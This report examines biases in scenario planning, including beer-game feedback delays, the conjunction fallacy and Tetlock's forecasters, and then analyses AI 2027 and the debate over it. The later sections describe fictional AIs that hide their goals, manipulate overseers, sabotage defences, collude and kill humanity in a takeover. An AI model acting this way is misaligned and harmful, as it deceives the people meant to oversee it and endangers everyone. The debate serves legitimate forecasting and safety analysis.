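Interactions are harder to see when effects arrive late and also affect the person who caused them. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, studied this with the beer game, which MIT developed to teach management students. A team of four plays a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the players ship beer to their customers and order more from their suppliers, and orders take at least three or four weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and an unfilled order for a case costs a dollar. The players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what consumers buy.

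The only outside change in the game is that consumers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week from then on. But in the 11 games that Sterman analyzed, with 44 players, orders and stocks rose and fell in large waves lasting about 21 weeks. Factory orders peaked at 32 cases a week on average. The teams' costs averaged ten times those of a computer that had the same limited information and followed a simple ordering rule with the best settings.

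Sterman fitted the following rule to each player's orders:

order = expected demand + α × (S′ − S − β × SL)

S is the player's stock, less any unfilled orders, and SL is the beer ordered but not yet received. S′ is the target level. Each week the player corrects a share α of the gap, counting a share β of the beer on its way. On average, the rule explained 71% of the variation in orders. Costs are lowest when α and β both equal 1, but the average β was 0.34, and only five players had a β above two-thirds. Sterman compares ignoring the beer on its way to ordering another dinner every time the waiter passes because the first has not yet come.

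An extra order fixes a shortage if little beer is already on its way, but creates a surplus if a lot is. In one game, a factory player whose orders took no account of the beer on its way (β = 0) responded to a shortage by ordering up to 50 cases a week, and later had 69 cases in stock.

After the game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what consumers had bought. Most drew demand that rose steeply and then fell. They blamed the customers for their trouble, and few suggested their own decisions had caused it. Some refused to believe the real pattern when they saw it. Sterman calls this an "open-loop" explanation because it attributes events to outside forces and leaves out the players' responses to one another. It is a single-driver plot in this report's terms, and the players gave this explanation soon after taking part in the interactions it leaves out.

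The players had some excuse, since most of them never saw consumer demand and the orders reaching them did swing. Sterman also discarded 37 of 48 games because of errors in the players' records, but the discarded games tended to have slightly higher costs, so the remaining ones probably understate the problem. *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets* criticises earlier experiments of this kind because they often kept the strength of the feedback fixed, left out market processes, and gave people no chance to learn.

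Sterman thinks the problem in the real economy is that firms do not know what their competitors have ordered, as in commercial construction and electronic components, rather than that managers forget their own orders. Companies building data centres could be in the same position if they all order chips and power equipment to meet the same shortage. A scenario that follows only one company's decisions would leave out the surplus they could create together.

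### Types of cause

Derbyshire and Wright (2017) make a related complaint from within scenario planning. In *Augmenting the intuitive logics scenario planning method* (*International Journal of Forecasting*), they argue that planners who use intuitive logics focus too much on what Aristotle called the efficient cause, the agent or event that brings a change about. Aristotle also distinguished the material cause (what a thing is made of), the formal cause (its structure) and the final cause (its purpose). A sculptor is the efficient cause of a statue, and the other three are the bronze, the shape and the reason for making it.

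For automation, the efficient cause might be a firm's decision to replace its call centre. The material causes would include cheap computing power, the formal causes would include the way the firm divides up work, and the final cause would be the profit it hopes to make. A storyline built on efficient causes would include the decision but might leave out the other three kinds of cause.

Their objection concerns the type of cause, so it would also apply to a story with a dozen different triggers. But it is related to interactions, because a trigger often works only under certain conditions, as a spark starts a fire only where there is something to burn. Writers who look only for triggers will leave out the conditions on which the triggers' effects depend.

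Derbyshire and Wright propose a step-by-step version of the workshop method that includes Aristotle's wider analysis of causation. This should bring more conditions into the discussion. But a group could list four types of cause for each event without asking what would happen if one were different, which it would need to ask to find an interaction.

Two papers suggest other changes. Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright (2016), in *The critical role of history in scenario thinking*, want planners to give history a central place, because studying past changes would help them think about what causes future ones. MacKay and Stoyanova (2016), in *Scenario planning with a sociological eye*, come closer to the problem of interactions. They discuss Scotland's 2014 independence referendum and argue that futures arise from interactions between people and the structures that limit or enable their actions.

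### What models and diagrams add

Environmental researchers often combine stories with models. A team writes a story about population, politics and technology, and modellers then calculate energy use or emissions consistent with it. Kemp-Benedict (2012), in *Telling better stories*, discusses the best-known set of this kind, the emissions scenarios that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published in 2000. He notes that they are both widely cited and widely criticized. The phrase "strengthening the story" in his subtitle suggests that he thought the narrative half of the method needed work.

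A model can calculate interactions between the quantities in its equations. Political choices and social values are usually part of the story and enter the model as fixed inputs, so only the writers can describe how they interact with the rest. The climate panel's set had four families of stories. One, a world of rapid growth and increasing global integration, had three versions that differed in energy technology. These versions show how much technology matters in that world, but the set did not include the same three for a world of separate regions, so readers cannot see whether the effect of technology depends on how connected the world is.

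Planners may reply that they use causal-loop diagrams to work out the interactions before they write the story. In these diagrams, arrows join variables. A plus sign on an arrow means that the two variables move in the same direction, and a minus sign means they move in opposite directions. A loop with an even number of minus signs reinforces a change, while one with an odd number counteracts it. Such a diagram can show many links at once, and a group that draws one has to look for feedback.

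This is a good reply, and Shell's 1972 scenarios were written after careful analysis. But an ordinary causal-loop diagram does not show every interaction. In Wack's example, one arrow would run from oil reserves to production and another from a country's need for money to production. The diagram would be the same whether the two effects added up or, as Wack thought, the effect of the reserves depended on the need for money. The arrows also do not usually give the size of an effect or its exact delay, so a player in the beer game, where delays caused much of the trouble, could draw the right loop and still order too much beer.

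### From the laboratory to the workshop

The participants in these experiments judged explanations, made predictions or managed stock, and none of them wrote a scenario. The tasks were also short. Students in one of Fernbach and colleagues' experiments took 5 to 10 minutes to complete the questionnaire, and a session of the beer game takes about 90 minutes, while GO-Science developed its 2023 scenarios through expert workshops, a consistency check and a vote. Expertise doesn't fully protect against these errors, since Fernbach and colleagues' practitioners neglected other causes in their own field, and Sterman's players included senior executives. But professional writers can revise their drafts, and reviewers can point out causes or links the writers missed.

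Crawford (2021), in *A Scientific Exploration of Scenario Planning, Thinking, and Cognitive Biases*, ran experiments closer to scenario planning. She tested creative, causal and evaluative thinking within intuitive logics, using high-threat and low-threat versions of short texts about organisations such as a zoo and a confectionery company. She concluded that even very small changes in information could bias participants' thinking in several ways. She also wrote that there was little robust evidence on how well scenario planning works. The limits she discussed in her own work included the lack of control conditions and the difference between laboratory and field.

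Researchers could test whether writing a story leads people to miss or omit interactions between drivers. They would give several teams the same drivers and the same amount of time. Half the teams would write narratives, and the other half would fill in a table showing how each driver's effect changes with the state of the others. The researchers would then count the interactions in each team's finished work and notes. Checking the notes would let them tell whether the story writers had overlooked an interaction or had found it and left it out.

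## Why a detailed story seems more likely than it is

Readers tend to find a scenario more convincing as the writer adds events, because each event gives them more to picture and makes it easier to see how one thing leads to another. But an added event can never make the scenario more likely to come true, and it usually makes it less likely.

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all (P(A and B) ≤ P(A)), because every future in which A and B both happen is also a future in which A happens. Suppose a scenario contains ten independent events, each with a 90% chance. The chance that all ten happen is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A reader could therefore find every event in the story very likely and still have good reason to think the whole story probably won't happen.

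Events in a good story do affect one another, so, as with Shell's oil regions, the chance of each event depends on the earlier ones:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

If the first of the ten events has a 90% chance and each later one has a 97% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a 68% chance. If the ten events always happen together or not at all, the story has a 90% chance. It cannot go higher, because a story is never more likely than its least likely event. If one event has a 20% chance, the whole story has at most a 20% chance, however well the rest fits together. Links between events can also lower the story's chance, for example if a tax on AI companies makes the next breakthrough less likely.

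The last term of the formula accounts for interactions. Suppose mass layoffs have a 10% chance if AI is capable but expensive, 10% if it is cheap but not very capable, and 60% if it is both capable and cheap. A planner who considered capability and price separately would have no reason to estimate 60%.

### Adding a cause to an event

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people often commit the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In one problem, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had worried about discrimination as a student, and ranked eight statements about her by probability. Most ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". As a group, Stanford doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability did the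 same. When the problem described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone avoided the error.

The events in a scenario usually cause one another, whereas being a feminist does not cause anyone to work in a bank. Tversky and Kahneman tested the effect of this kind of link by asking 115 students about Mr F., a man picked at random from a health survey. Of the students, 58% thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the researchers changed the question so that the man over 55 was a different person, Mr G., the error rate fell to 29%, although old age and heart attacks were as common as before. The connection between the two facts had made the combination seem likely.

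They also asked 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982 to estimate the chances of events in 1983. Most were analysts in industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would completely suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times as high. (These are geometric means, which a few very high answers distort less than an ordinary average.) In a similar question, the average estimate was 0.22% for a 30% fall in American oil consumption and 0.36% for the same fall combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

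Tversky and Kahneman think people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than to judge how likely it is that both will happen. An invasion of Poland might well have ended diplomatic relations. A forecaster who focuses on that strong link starts with a high probability and does not lower it enough to account for the small chance of an invasion.

*Conjunction Fallacy*, an online essay on these experiments, rules out the possibility that the forecasters took "suspension" to mean a suspension without an invasion, because each group saw only one of the two statements. A better objection is that forecasters who did not see the mention of Poland may have failed to think of an invasion, in which case 0.14% was too low and 0.47% may have been reasonable. The practitioners studied by Fernbach and colleagues also neglected causes that nobody had mentioned. The experiment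 cannot separate this explanation from the conjunction fallacy, and both may be right. Under either explanation, the forecasters' estimates depended on whether someone had told them a story.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has a broader objection. According to Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, he argues that many such errors disappear when researchers ask about frequencies, such as how many people out of 100, instead of the probability of a single case. This matters for surveys of heart attacks but helps scenario planners less, because they are considering a particular year and have no list of 100 similar years to count.

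### Judging by the weakest link

To explain the appeal of scenarios, Kahneman and Tversky (1981) suggested in *The Simulation Heuristic* that people often judge how likely an outcome is by running a kind of mental model and noticing how easily it produces that outcome. Borrowing from cross-country skiing, they called a change "downhill" if it makes a story more normal or coherent and "uphill" if it brings in something unlikely. A good scenario leads from the present to the outcome mostly through downhill changes, with no large uphill ones.

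They observed informally that how plausible a scenario seems depends much more on its weakest link than on the number of links. This would explain why long stories seem so likely. For example, a story with ten independent steps at 90% each has a stronger weakest link than one with three independent steps at 90%, 90% and 70%, so it would tend to seem more plausible. But its probability is 35%, compared with 57% for the shorter story.

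Kahneman and Tversky also studied what people change when they imagine events turning out differently. Students read about Mr Jones, who drove home from work by an unusual route, stopped at an amber light, and died when a drugged teenager drove a truck into his car as he set off again. They completed the sentence "If only...". In this version, 33 students changed the route and only 2 changed the time he left the office. In another version, he took his usual route but left early, and 16 students changed the time while 8 changed the route. Nobody mentioned that he would have survived if he had reached the junction two or three seconds earlier.

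The crash required two separate journeys to cross at the same moment, but the students looked for something unusual in one man's day. They also tended to imagine changes involving whichever person they were thinking about. When they spoke for the teenager's relatives, 68% removed the teenager from the scene, but when they spoke for Mr Jones's relatives, only 28% mentioned the teenager. If scenario writers do the same, they will look for turning points in the choices of their main character, perhaps a government or a company, and miss the effects of two developments that happen to coincide.

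Kahneman and Tversky hypothesized that people who judge how likely a future is by imagining how it could come about would overestimate the likelihood of futures with dramatic turning points and underestimate the likelihood of those produced by slow change. They noted that nobody had done the research.

### The same evidence in a different order

Jurors also have to turn scattered facts into an account of what happened. Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, asked whether the ease of building a story affects the verdict. They reduced a real murder trial to 100 sentences, 50 for the prosecution and 50 for the defence. 130 students listened to a recording and chose between murder and not guilty. Some heard a side's evidence in the order the events happened, and others in the order the witnesses testified.

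| Share of students who chose guilty | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

All the students heard the same 100 sentences, but the conviction rate ranged from 31% to 78% depending on the order of the evidence. The students also rated a side's case as stronger when it came in story order. Pennington and Hastie argue that jurors accept the account that seems most complete, consistent and plausible, and feel less sure when more than one account is coherent. The effect of order could partly reflect understanding rather than bias, since someone who follows the evidence better may weigh it better. But better understanding of the same facts should not make the verdict depend on which side is easier to follow.

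A rival story does not always make the first one less convincing. *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008) describes an experiment by McKenzie, Lee and Chen in which a weak prosecution case produced more guilty verdicts when the defence offered a weak story than when it offered none. A planner who adds a weak alternative to a favoured scenario might make the favourite seem more likely in the same way. The comparison is loose, because jurors judge a past event and must choose a verdict, while a planning team can keep several futures open.

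### Experts who imagined too much

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested scenarios on people who forecast politics and economics for a living. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports nearly twenty years of their predictions. He found that "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily, generally forecast better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything.

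The scenario exercises covered the possible break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* describes the Canadian exercise. Experts first gave probabilities for the simple question, and these added up to 1.0, as they should. They then gave probabilities for more detailed branches, which combined different election results for the separatist party, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony. The total rose to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among foxes. According to the economics site Econlib (2006), foxes who specialised in the subject were the most affected. Tetlock's explanation is that the images are vivid and "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

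When probabilities add up to more than 100%, people can divide each one by the total, but this does not restore the original forecast. Suppose an expert starts with an 80% chance that Canada stays together and a 20% chance that it breaks up. The expert then imagines four ways it could break up, gives each 15%, and leaves the 80% unchanged. The total is now 140%, and dividing by it gives Canada a 57% chance of staying together and a 43% chance of breaking up. The chance of a break-up has more than doubled because the expert imagined more ways it could happen.

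In a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte reports that forecasters' probabilities added up to more than 100%, and that the excess was larger when scenarios were more detailed and when they described change rather than things staying the same. When Tetlock pointed out the error, hedgehogs tended to go back to their earlier forecasts, while foxes moved towards the numbers from the scenario exercise. Collins writes that this reduced the foxes' accuracy to the level of the hedgehogs. The AI Futures Project has similarly acknowledged that writing a scenario can make it seem more likely than it is.

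The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence than the totals. Canada did not break up, so any exercise that made a break-up seem likelier was bound to score badly, and two subjects is a small sample. LeCompte also calls the evidence on accuracy limited. But probabilities that add up to 2.09 are a mistake whatever happened to Canada. This is a problem for anyone who wants planners to consider more combinations of drivers, because the people who were best at holding several ideas at once were the most confused by the exercise.

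The tendency to overrate detailed stories might be useful. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker reported two experiments on how scenarios affect people's confidence ranges and two on whether their beliefs were coherent. A confidence range is one that someone is, say, 90% sure contains the true value, and overconfident people give ranges that are too narrow. Schoemaker concluded that scenarios seem to help by using one set of biases, such as the conjunction fallacy, against another, such as overconfidence. A manager who is certain oil will cost between $60 and $80 a barrel might read a vivid story about oil at $150, overrate its likelihood, and widen the range.

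A scenario can correct a reader's error only if its own error is about the same size and points in the opposite direction. Shell's managers in 1971 expected business as usual, so a push towards change probably helped them. Tetlock's experts already gave too much probability to change, according to LeCompte, and the push made that worse. People who read about AI may hold either view, so the same scenario could correct one reader and mislead another.

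### When multiplying gives too low a number

Someone who knows about the conjunction fallacy can easily make the opposite mistake, called the multiple-stage error. They divide an outcome into many steps, give each a modest probability, multiply the probabilities, and conclude that the outcome is very unlikely.

Suppose a sceptic lists five steps to mass unemployment from AI. Developers must build capable systems, the systems must become cheap, firms must adopt them, the law must allow it, and the workers must fail to find other jobs. If the sceptic gives each step a 50% chance and multiplies, the result is about 3%. But capable systems attract investment that lowers their price, and cheap, capable systems give firms more reason to adopt them and to press for changes in the law. If the first step still has a 50% chance but each later step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened,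 the result is about 20%. The sceptic used the chance of each step as it looks today instead of its chance given that the earlier steps have happened.

Even the correct probability for these five steps would not be the probability of mass unemployment, which could also happen without AI. If an outcome has ten independent routes, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one of them produces it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A story about any one route would deserve scepticism, even though the outcome is more likely than not. The chance is lower if the routes depend on the same conditions, and only 10% if all ten open together or not at all. Positive dependence, which makes a long chain of events more likely, therefore makes it less likely that at least one of several routes works.

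Kahneman and Tversky expected people to underrate outcomes that could come about in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a plan. The planner expects success because each step should work and each possible failure seems remote. Yet a plan that needs ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of working, fails about 65% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman therefore warned against using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities, although they thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible.

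A planner can therefore infer little about how likely an outcome is from the low probability of one story that leads to it. Critics who multiply the probabilities of a scenario's steps may show that its particular sequence of events is improbable without weakening its main warning. Its defenders have a similar problem, because readers who find the sequence convincing have learned about only one route to the outcome.

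### Probability or plausibility

In 2008 Granger Morgan and David Keith, who study energy and climate policy, applied this psychology to projections of energy use and carbon dioxide emissions. These projections had been consistently overconfident, and analysts often explored the uncertainty through detailed storylines without probabilities, as the climate panel had done in 2000. Morgan and Keith argued that detail makes a storyline seem more probable and makes it harder to imagine other ways to reach the same result. They concluded that scenarios are more likely to narrow the range of futures people consider than to widen it. They wanted analysts to make projections for particular decisions and attach probabilities to ranges of outcomes.

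This contradicts Schoemaker, who thought scenarios could reduce overconfidence. The difference may depend on which scenarios the reader receives. A set with extreme and contrasting outcomes could widen the range of outcomes the reader considers plausible, while a single detailed story, or several with similar outcomes, could narrow it. Morgan and Keith relied on existing research about judgement and did not directly compare the two.

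Their argument about decisions is stronger. A government deciding how much to spend on protection against a cyberattack or a recession needs some idea of which is more likely. If the planners give no probabilities, officials will use their own, probably without writing them down.

Defenders of the workshop method answer that probability is the wrong measure for the futures they study. *Potential surprise theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* (Derbyshire, 2017) supports them with the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle. Shackle proposed that people choosing between strategies should consider the possible gains and losses from each, and how hard each outcome is to believe, which he called its "potential surprise". Probabilities of rival outcomes have to add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another. Degrees of surprise have no fixed total, so a planner may find several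 incompatible futures equally unsurprising. Shackle wrote to Shell's chief economist that he saw an "essential unity" between his ideas and the company's scenario planning.

Shackle rejected probability mainly because some decisions, which he called crucial, permanently change the circumstances in which people make them. Derbyshire's example is a country's choice of a new weapon. Its enemies develop weapons in response, so the country can never repeat the choice under the same conditions and learn how often it works out well. Shackle contrasted crucial decisions with those that people can repeat many times, for which probability is suitable. Many decisions about AI look crucial. Derbyshire acknowledges that mainstream economists have generally treated both kinds of decision alike since the 1950s, by letting people assign subjective probabilities to events that happen only once.

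Under Shackle's theory, a total of 2.09 would not be a contradiction if Tetlock's experts were really reporting how believable each branch seemed. But Tetlock asked for probabilities, and an official who used the answers to divide a budget would be misled.

Adding an event to a story can never make it less surprising, just as it can never make it more probable. Tversky and Kahneman point out that the conjunction rule also holds in several alternatives to standard probability, including possibility theory, which grades outcomes by how possible they are. But a longer story need not be more surprising. One natural way to measure surprise treats a chain of events as only as surprising as its most surprising event, so a story made of ten unsurprising events is unsurprising. On that measure, it is correct to judge a story by its most surprising event, but a reader who then takes "unsurprising"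 to mean "likely" makes the error that Morgan and Keith feared.

Whether probabilities about the distant future are informative also depends on the subject. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, examined forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. This is evidence against rejecting probabilities altogether, though both subjects change slowly and AI does not. Brookings' *The rise of the futurists* is cautious about scenarios on AI and security. Asking what is possible instead of what is probable avoids some errors, but many biases remain.

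Part of the dispute comes from assigning probabilities to whole stories. The workshop planners' advice to treat four scenarios as equally likely makes sense if each scenario stands for a quarter of the possible futures, but not if it stands only for the story as written. If the 1,024 combinations of ten drivers were all equally likely, each story would have a chance of about 0.1%, and the names and dates the writers added would lower it further. Probabilities are more useful for the outcomes that matter to a decision, such as unemployment above 10% by 2030, whichever story leads there.

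In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a recent method from RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team breaks its scenarios down into questions, collects forecasts on them, and uses the probabilities and the forecasters' reasons to update the scenarios. If an answer is surprising or contradicts a key assumption, the team reviews how it divided the scenarios into questions. Forecasting each question separately would still miss interactions between events, so a team would also need conditional forecasts, which give the chance of one event if another happens.

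## AI 2027 and the dispute over what it holds fixed

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) attracted far more attention than most narrative scenarios, and its authors and critics have argued in public about what it leaves out. It describes an American company that automates its own research and builds AI far more capable than people, leading by 2030 to either human extinction or something close to utopia. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the team's draft in a livelier style.

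### How the team wrote it

The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and did it again. They first finished the ending in which everyone dies, and later added the other branch because they wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

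AI 2027 aimed for predictive accuracy, so each step describes what seemed most likely to happen next. This procedure tends to leave out shocks. Suppose that every month there is a 5% chance of a shock that would change the course of AI, such as a war over Taiwan or a sweeping new law. In any given month, the most likely outcome is no shock, so a writer who always picks the most likely next step will write 30 months without one. But the chance of 30 months without a shock is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%.

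In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), admires the scenario and agrees with its grim forecast, but makes a similar criticism, calling the scenario "unrealistically smooth". Adding a few strange events would make it more realistic in one way and less in another, since any particular strange event is unlikely. Harms also points out that shocks can slow AI down more than they can speed it up. The most likely year for a breakthrough therefore comes earlier than the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks it has an even chance of happening. The AI 2027 team knew this, and when they published, 2027 was their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, while their medians were somewhat later.

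### From automated research to two endings

OpenBrain, the main company in the story, is a fictional stand-in for the leading American developer. Its rivals are three to nine months behind. In late 2025 OpenBrain is building the world's largest data centres and has a system, Agent-1, that is very good at helping with AI research. Each system speeds up work on the next. Agent-2 arrives in January 2027 and never stops learning, and Chinese spies soon steal it. Agent-3 follows in March and reasons in an internal code that people cannot read. By September, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and thinks about 50 times as fast.

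OpenBrain's staff find signs that Agent-4 may not share their goals, and a newspaper reports this in October 2027. DeepCent, the Chinese rival, is only two months behind. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 wins the trust of the people who are supposed to control it. A joint successor, Consensus-1, eventually replaces the American and Chinese AIs, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain stops relying on Agent-4, and the American companies merge their projects and build new systems whose reasoning people can follow.

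| Driver | What it does in AI 2027 |
|---|---|
| AI capability | Rises ever faster, because each system speeds up work on the next |
| Lead among American companies | Stays with OpenBrain |
| China's AI programme | Responds to American progress by centralising its work and stealing Agent-2 |
| American government | Pays more attention as AI improves, moving it from fifth to second on its list of priorities |
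| Human control of AI | Fails in the race ending and holds in the slowdown ending |
| Defences against an AI attack | Barely improve |
| Wars, scandals and other outside shocks | Play almost no part |

This is close to a single-driver plot, with AI capability as the driver. But the turning point depends on an interaction between the warning signs about Agent-4 and the distance to the nearest rival. If DeepCent were two years behind, the warning signs would probably lead OpenBrain to pause, because pausing would do it little harm. With DeepCent two months behind, OpenBrain could lose its lead by pausing.

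The two endings of AI 2027 differ in what OpenBrain chooses to do, but DeepCent is equally close in both. Readers therefore cannot see how that interaction would change if the rival were far away.

In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo said that much of the story follows from AI because AI becomes so important that "everything else just sort of gets steamrolled by it", and the history of the world becomes the history of AI. He may be right that AI will matter more than, say, an ordinary recession, but that does not justify holding fixed factors that AI itself would change, such as medicine or computer security.

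### Buterin's objection

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made this point in detail three months after the scenario came out. In *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025), he set aside whether superhuman AI would arrive by 2027 and whether it would be dangerous by default. He objected that, in the scenario, the leading AI gains enormous economic and destructive power while everyone else's economic and defensive abilities stay roughly the same. Yet a chart in the scenario shows cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, even in the race ending.

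Buterin began with the biological attack. He estimated that better ventilation and ultraviolet light might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, tests that immediately tell people they are infected by a factor of 3, and simple ways of strengthening the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction. A disease that normally passes from each infected person to 15 others would pass to fewer than one, and would die out. The figures are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the three measures work independently, but Buterin thinks much stronger defences are possible.

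He also expects constant monitoring for new viruses to detect a weapon that spreads quietly. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings. These defences would not have to work perfectly, because an AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose and might be deterred by a high chance that its attack would partly fail.

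Buterin reasons the same way about computer security and persuasion. Software developers with very capable AI could find the flaws in their own code before releasing it. People could use their own AI to help them resist a persuasive one, even if theirs was somewhat less capable.

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters whether defence is held fixed. Suppose attack and defence both start at a strength of 1. If AI makes attack ten times as strong and defence stays at 1, the ratio of attack to defence is 10. If AI also makes defence eight times as strong, the ratio is 10 ÷ 8, or 1.25. The attacker is equally strong in both cases, but its advantage is much smaller in the second.

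Buterin says his argument holds only if Consensus-1 does not control all the authorities responsible for physical security, cannot disable every defence by hacking, and does not control information so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves. He thinks people can influence all three conditions. Whether the leading AI could easily eliminate everyone else is, in his words, "a knob whose position is very much up for debate".

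This disagreement affects policy. If defence is hopeless, the main task is to make sure the first superintelligence is benevolent, and it may make sense to concentrate AI development in one trusted project. If defence can keep up, concentration is a danger because it removes the parties who could build the defences. Buterin therefore worries more than many people in AI safety about racing to beat China and about restricting openly available models.

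### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo (2025) answered the essay point by point when he shared it on the forum LessWrong, in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He agreed, among other things, that longer timelines would leave more room for defensive technology and that building a single dominant AI should not be the only plan. But he disputed who would supply the defences. In the race ending, nobody learns how to make AIs loyal to people, and the first superintelligences use their lead to prevent rivals, by arranging a merger or driving other companies out of business. The systems that design vaccines, sensors and secure software are therefore the ones that intend to take over, and they could fund many impressive defensive projects while neglecting those that would stop them.

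He also did not think a trustworthy rival a few months behind would be enough. He expected a six-month lead to be decisive, and said he would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of one another. Even then, at least one of them would need an AI that was actually on people's side, and he expected the extra work this required to delay that company by more than three months.

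In the toy case, Kokotajlo can accept that AI could make defence eight times as strong if someone other than the attacker builds the defences. If Consensus-1 builds them and makes sure they fail against its own attack, effective defence stays at 1 and the ratio stays at 10. If people also abandon their older protections because they trust the new ones, defence might fall to 0.5, which would raise the ratio to 20.

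Both men think AI progress changes defence, but they disagree about the direction. Buterin thinks more capable AI strengthens people's defences if several independent parties have it. Kokotajlo expects a single group of AIs with its own goals to control it, so the same progress leaves people's defences useless or worse. The effect of AI capability on safety depends on how widely people share control of AI, so the two factors interact. AI 2027 takes a position on this interaction that readers could easily mistake for an oversight.

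Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, questioned whether the AIs could hold back defensive work without anyone noticing. He argued that OpenBrain's employees do not want to die, so they could ask the AI for its 50 most promising ideas for defence and ask human experts for theirs. A good idea that only the humans proposed would be suspicious, and the company could train the AI not to hide such ideas. Kokotajlo replied that most people would not want OpenAI to gain enormous unaccountable power, and outside experts could easily list ten good safeguards that it has not adopted, yet few people conclude that the company is malicious. He thought employees would likewise be unable to agree on whether their AI was dangerous or merely had different priorities.

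Lukas Finnveden, another contributor, thought the comparison understated the employees' power over their AIs. He thought it would be closer to the power that the whole American government and civil society have over OpenAI than to the power of a few non-profit groups. Kokotajlo granted that things would be different if everyone at OpenBrain distrusted the AI and wanted the defences, but he had imagined that the leaders would trust it and only a few junior staff would worry. The outcome depends on which of these situations occurs, and therefore on company politics as much as on technology.

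Davidson also doubted that a six-month lead would be decisive, because an AI would need years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover. If so, the world would be much safer if at least one company had a trustworthy AI, even if the others did not, and governments should avoid merging all the companies into one project. Finnveden cautioned that several superintelligences, if none were trustworthy, might cooperate against humanity and divide the gains.

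Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, offered the only present-day evidence in the exchange. He asked why, if defensive AI naturally keeps pace with harmful AI, nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that some develop while using chatbots. A single example cannot settle a question about superintelligence, but it shows that people may fail to build a defence that the technology allows.

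Kokotajlo conceded that he expected real events to be "a lot less... clean" than the story, because history is usually messy and the team had been under pressure to keep things simple and short. He could imagine a messy war in place of the sudden biological attack, although he still expected humans to lose. He challenged Buterin to write his own version in three to five pages, and predicted that Buterin would struggle to say who would build the defensive tools, and when.

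### The steps that the story passes over quickly

Other critics focused on which parts of the scenario the writers described in detail. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing sceptic about current AI methods, argues in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that the writers use narrative technique where they should be forecasting. He finds the political scenes vivid and the technical steps vague. The scenario does not explain how Agent-2's synthetic training data would produce such a large improvement, he says, or what Agent-4's algorithmic breakthroughs consist of. Where technical detail is missing, the writers move to a briefing for the president, and the reader learns that Agent-3 is impressive only from the officials' worry about it.

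A reader who judges a story by how easily it flows could accept such a gap because the scenes on either side are believable. Marcus's own estimate has a different fault, the multiple-stage error. He assumes that the story needs eight developments, gives each a 5% chance, treats them as independent for simplicity, and multiplies to get about 4 in 100 billion. If the first development has a 5% chance and each of the others has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the result is about 4 in 10,000, ten million times higher, and even that covers only one route to catastrophe.

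*Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (Kaveh, 2026) makes a narrower complaint about the ending. Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, accepts that superhuman AI is possible, but objects that extinction scenarios devote tens of thousands of words to the computer science and only "two or three vague paragraphs" to the killing. He argues that it would take a long time to move enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation, or to prepare a coordinated global attack without being detected.

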